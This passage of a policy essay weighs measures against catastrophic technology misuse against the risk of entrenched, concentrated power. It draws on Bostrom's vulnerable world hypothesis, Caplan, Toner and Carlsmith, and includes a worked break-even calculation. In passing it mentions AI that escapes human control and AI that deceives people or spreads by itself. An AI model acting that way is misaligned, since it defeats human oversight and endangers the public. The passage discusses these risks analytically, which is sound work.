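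A government ban on nuclear physics might also have exposed the secret it was meant to protect. Physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason, and one of them might have published it in protest. If each of 100 people who know a secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In the late 1970s, for example, the American magazine The Progressive published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

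When the evidence of a danger is secret, published criteria and a duty to give notice and reasons can't restrain a controller. Judges or legislators with security clearance could examine the evidence, but the public would have to trust them. An official could also invent a secret danger to justify silencing a rival. The government's request to pause AI research into cryptography raised a mild version of this problem, because outsiders knew the subject but not the weaknesses.

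#### A rule that every country must enforce

If one person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that failed to police its laboratories would endanger all the others. Bostrom points out that even a well-run country would do so if it refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy. Other countries would need the power to overrule it, which would require something close to a world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by such a government would have nowhere else to go.

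Some worldwide rules don't need a world government. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country should rush if the rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so your country should probably hold back too. Each country then has a reason to keep an agreement not to rush, as long as it can check that the other is keeping it.

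Carlsmith's example concerns AI that escapes human control, which threatens both governments. The logic is weaker for misuse, because terrorists have no reason to hold back and a government that wants to stop them may not be able to. Carlsmith also warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power and can strengthen authoritarian countries relative to others.

### Bostrom's argument for stronger control

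Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The "semi-anarchic default condition" is the present world order, which has three relevant features:

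- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The black ball most relevant to misuse is a weapon that anybody can make. Other black balls might tempt states to strike first, lead millions of people to each contribute a little to a shared disaster, or cause a catastrophe by accident.

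Bostrom then considers how to survive a black ball. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself disastrous. Slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research would buy time, but it wouldn't help if no good defence existed. Restricting materials wouldn't work if the ingredients were widely available.

Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction helps surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose a weapon could require anywhere between 1 and 100,000 people, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2). The range covers five powers of ten, so halving would protect against only about 6% of the possible weapons.

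The remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

Such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent parties to approve its use might reduce the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. That would protect people's privacy, but whoever controlled the monitors could still tell them to look for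 protesters.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. The argument gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers, and he suggests starting with limited measures, such as better tracking of biotechnology equipment.

#### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

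The economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise that technology is making small groups more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or similar threats. Tests now show a rapid rise in AI models' hacking ability, but they don't measure how much harm small groups cause with those models.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes two other premises, one of which is that surveillance leaves the number of would-be destroyers unchanged. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates more of them, like the scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. But a novel can't show how common this is, and doubling the number of destroyers would add little risk if halving it does little to reduce the risk.

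Ćirković also rejects the idea that inventions arrive at random. He proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This could make restrictions much more precise, but a detailed map would also show terrorists what to look for. If its makers kept it secret for that reason, the public couldn't check the restrictions based on it.

### Caplan's warning about world government

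The economist Bryan Caplan had already examined the opposite danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or lucky.

Caplan thinks Nazi and Communist totalitarianism ended largely by luck. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders such as Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were unwilling to continue the old systems.

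These leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A totalitarian government could prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then miss foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

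New technology could also help a totalitarian government survive a change of leader. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would make much difference, since earlier regimes already controlled them. The real threat to those regimes was secret doubters inside the ruling party. He imagines brain scans that could expose these doubters, but an AI that read every official's messages might do so sooner.

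Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he argues that alarmed people usually overestimate the danger, and warns that exaggerated fears could justify a world government that turns out to be worse than the danger itself. Concentrated power can also make other disasters more likely, because officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

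Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one remains. He admits that these figures are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on the number of independent countries.

In a footnote to the chapter, Caplan considers Bostrom's suggestion that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world. He replies that modern communications would prevent the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. The short lag between closed and open models supports him so far. If AI companies automate their own research and keep the results internal, his reply will become much weaker.

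### Toner's reply that most technologies are grey

Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, borrows the distinction between dynamism and stasis from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamism means "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", while stasis values stability and control. Toner considers worldwide surveillance an extreme example of stasis. She also criticises efforts to prevent misuse by limiting who has dangerous technology, and the assumption that fewer AI projects are better.

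Toner accepts that pure black balls might exist, and says humanity is probably doomed if they do. But she thinks many dangerous technologies are grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them. She therefore disputes that the possibility of a black ball justifies treating every dangerous technology as one. People who focus on the worst case also tend to overlook how much harm their solutions would do if the worst case never arose.

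For grey technologies, Toner prefers transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits and technologies that favour defence. She values open models, but supports some "precautionary friction" before developers release the most advanced ones. She recognises that catastrophic misuse could also end dynamism, but believes that preventing such misuse by massively concentrating power would be a failure too.

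Toner's argument is a good reason to require evidence about each technology before adopting extreme controls. But it offers no protection against a true black ball, and she admits she doesn't have a full set of solutions. Bostrom's short-term proposals are also closer to hers than his Panopticon suggests, since both support defensive technology and better whistleblower systems. Their main practical disagreement is over whether to build a general system of control before anyone has identified a specific threat.

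### The break-even rule

One way to compare misuse with entrenchment (power concentration that has taken hold) is to multiply the change in each risk by how bad the outcome would be. A measure is worth adopting only if:

Δ*p*ₘ × *L*ₘ > Δ*p*ₑ × *L*ₑ

Δ*p*ₘ is the fall in the probability of catastrophic misuse, and *L*ₘ is the loss that misuse would cause. Δ*p*ₑ is the rise in the probability of entrenchment, and *L*ₑ is the loss from entrenchment. Ordinary drawbacks, such as blocked research, would also count against the measure.

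Somebody can gain power without Δ*p*ₑ increasing. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how it becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a restriction on AI models would last ten years. Over that decade, it would reduce the probability of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 1% and raise the probability of entrenchment from 1% to 1.2%. Entrenchment would be three times as bad, so the losses are 100 and 300. The restriction passes:

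0.01 × 100 = 1.0, which is greater than 0.002 × 300 = 0.6

The answer can change if dangerous models spread anyway after a few years while the registers and licensing offices remain. If the risk of misuse is spread evenly over the decade, a restriction that works for six years prevents only 0.6 percentage points of it, which equals the added risk from concentrated power. A restriction that works for less than six years therefore adds more risk than it prevents. One that works for six months would prevent 0.05 points and still add 0.6.

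If the new powers ended when the protection did, the risk of entrenchment might also fall, and even a short restriction could be acceptable. Much therefore depends on whether someone other than the controller can end the restriction.

The next table shows how far each estimate would have to move to reverse the answer if the others stayed the same.

| Estimate | Value in the example | When the answer reverses |
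|---|---|---|
| Loss from misuse, which depends on the offence-defence balance | 100 | Below 60 |
| How long the restriction works | 10 years | Below 6 years |
| Rise in entrenchment risk above what would happen anyway | 0.2 percentage points | Above 0.33 percentage points |
| Loss from entrenchment, which depends on whether people can reverse it | 300 | Above 500 |

The rule depends on how much a measure changes each risk, so the size of a risk does not by itself justify a measure. Carlsmith reasons similarly about delaying superintelligence. He assumes that other threats to humanity's survival pose a combined risk of 0.1% a year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than about 0.1 percentage points, however high that risk was at first.

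Expert surveys rarely provide the numbers needed for this choice. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. That category includes AI that deceives people or spreads by itself, as well as AI that helps people make weapons, so the figure doesn't isolate the risk from misuse. It also doesn't measure how much a particular policy would reduce the risk.

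### What would change the estimates

#### The offence-defence balance

This estimate affects how likely we expect misuse to be and how much damage we expect it to do. For hacking, the most useful evidence would be whether successful attacks increase in the months after the release of a much stronger open model. If defenders repair flaws quickly enough to keep losses stable, there is less reason to restrict the next model.

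In biology, researchers could compare how often novices complete difficult but harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. A large improvement with AI would strengthen the case for restrictions, especially if the tasks required no materials that suppliers could screen. The case would be weaker if countries showed that they could make and distribute a new vaccine within weeks.

#### How long a restriction holds

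Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that most restrictions on models would protect people only briefly. The lag might be longer for dangerous biology, and testers could measure it. A theft of closed weights would shorten the lag, while an enforceable agreement between the United States and China might lengthen it. How much a delay protects people also depends on how many repairs defenders finish in that time.

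#### How concentrated power would be anyway

Only the concentration that a measure adds should count against it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that a few companies already control computing power, cloud services, models and the ways these reach customers. If they would keep that control without the measure, Δ*p*ₑ may be small. But it could also be large, because removing one of the last two rivals matters much more than removing one of ten. Regularly counting the independent developers within a few months of the leader would help distinguish these cases.

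A catastrophe could concentrate power too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments might respond to the danger of misuse by imposing intense surveillance and limiting AI to a trusted minority, which could lead to permanent totalitarian rule. In the worked example, suppose that one in ten catastrophic attacks would end this way. Preventing a 1% chance of an attack would then also prevent a 0.1% chance of entrenchment, halving the net rise in entrenchment risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. How governments behave after smaller attacks, including whether they give up their emergency powers, would be evidence about how likely a catastrophe is to entrench power.

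#### Whether people can reverse the outcome

People disagree most about the loss from entrenchment. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that life under an AI monopoly might be tolerable, because with superintelligence even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a good life while giving up very little. A commenter replies that many powerful people enjoy dominating others, and that ordinary people won political rights because they could threaten their rulers. Caplan thinks that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If so, *L*ₑ could exceed *L*ₘ by far more than the worked example assumes.

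History gives some reason to expect recovery from totalitarian rule. Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a permanent regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. It adds that no regime has come close. But AI could weaken several of the forces that ended earlier regimes, for instance by replacing disloyal officials.

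The best warning signs of entrenched power would be whether the people who control AI still obey courts when they lose a case, whether an army could function without soldiers who might refuse orders, and how many independent countries have AI nearly as capable as the best. If only one country did, entrenchment would be much harder to reverse. For misuse, the comparable question is whether a society could contain an attack and rebuild afterwards, which large emergency exercises could partly test.
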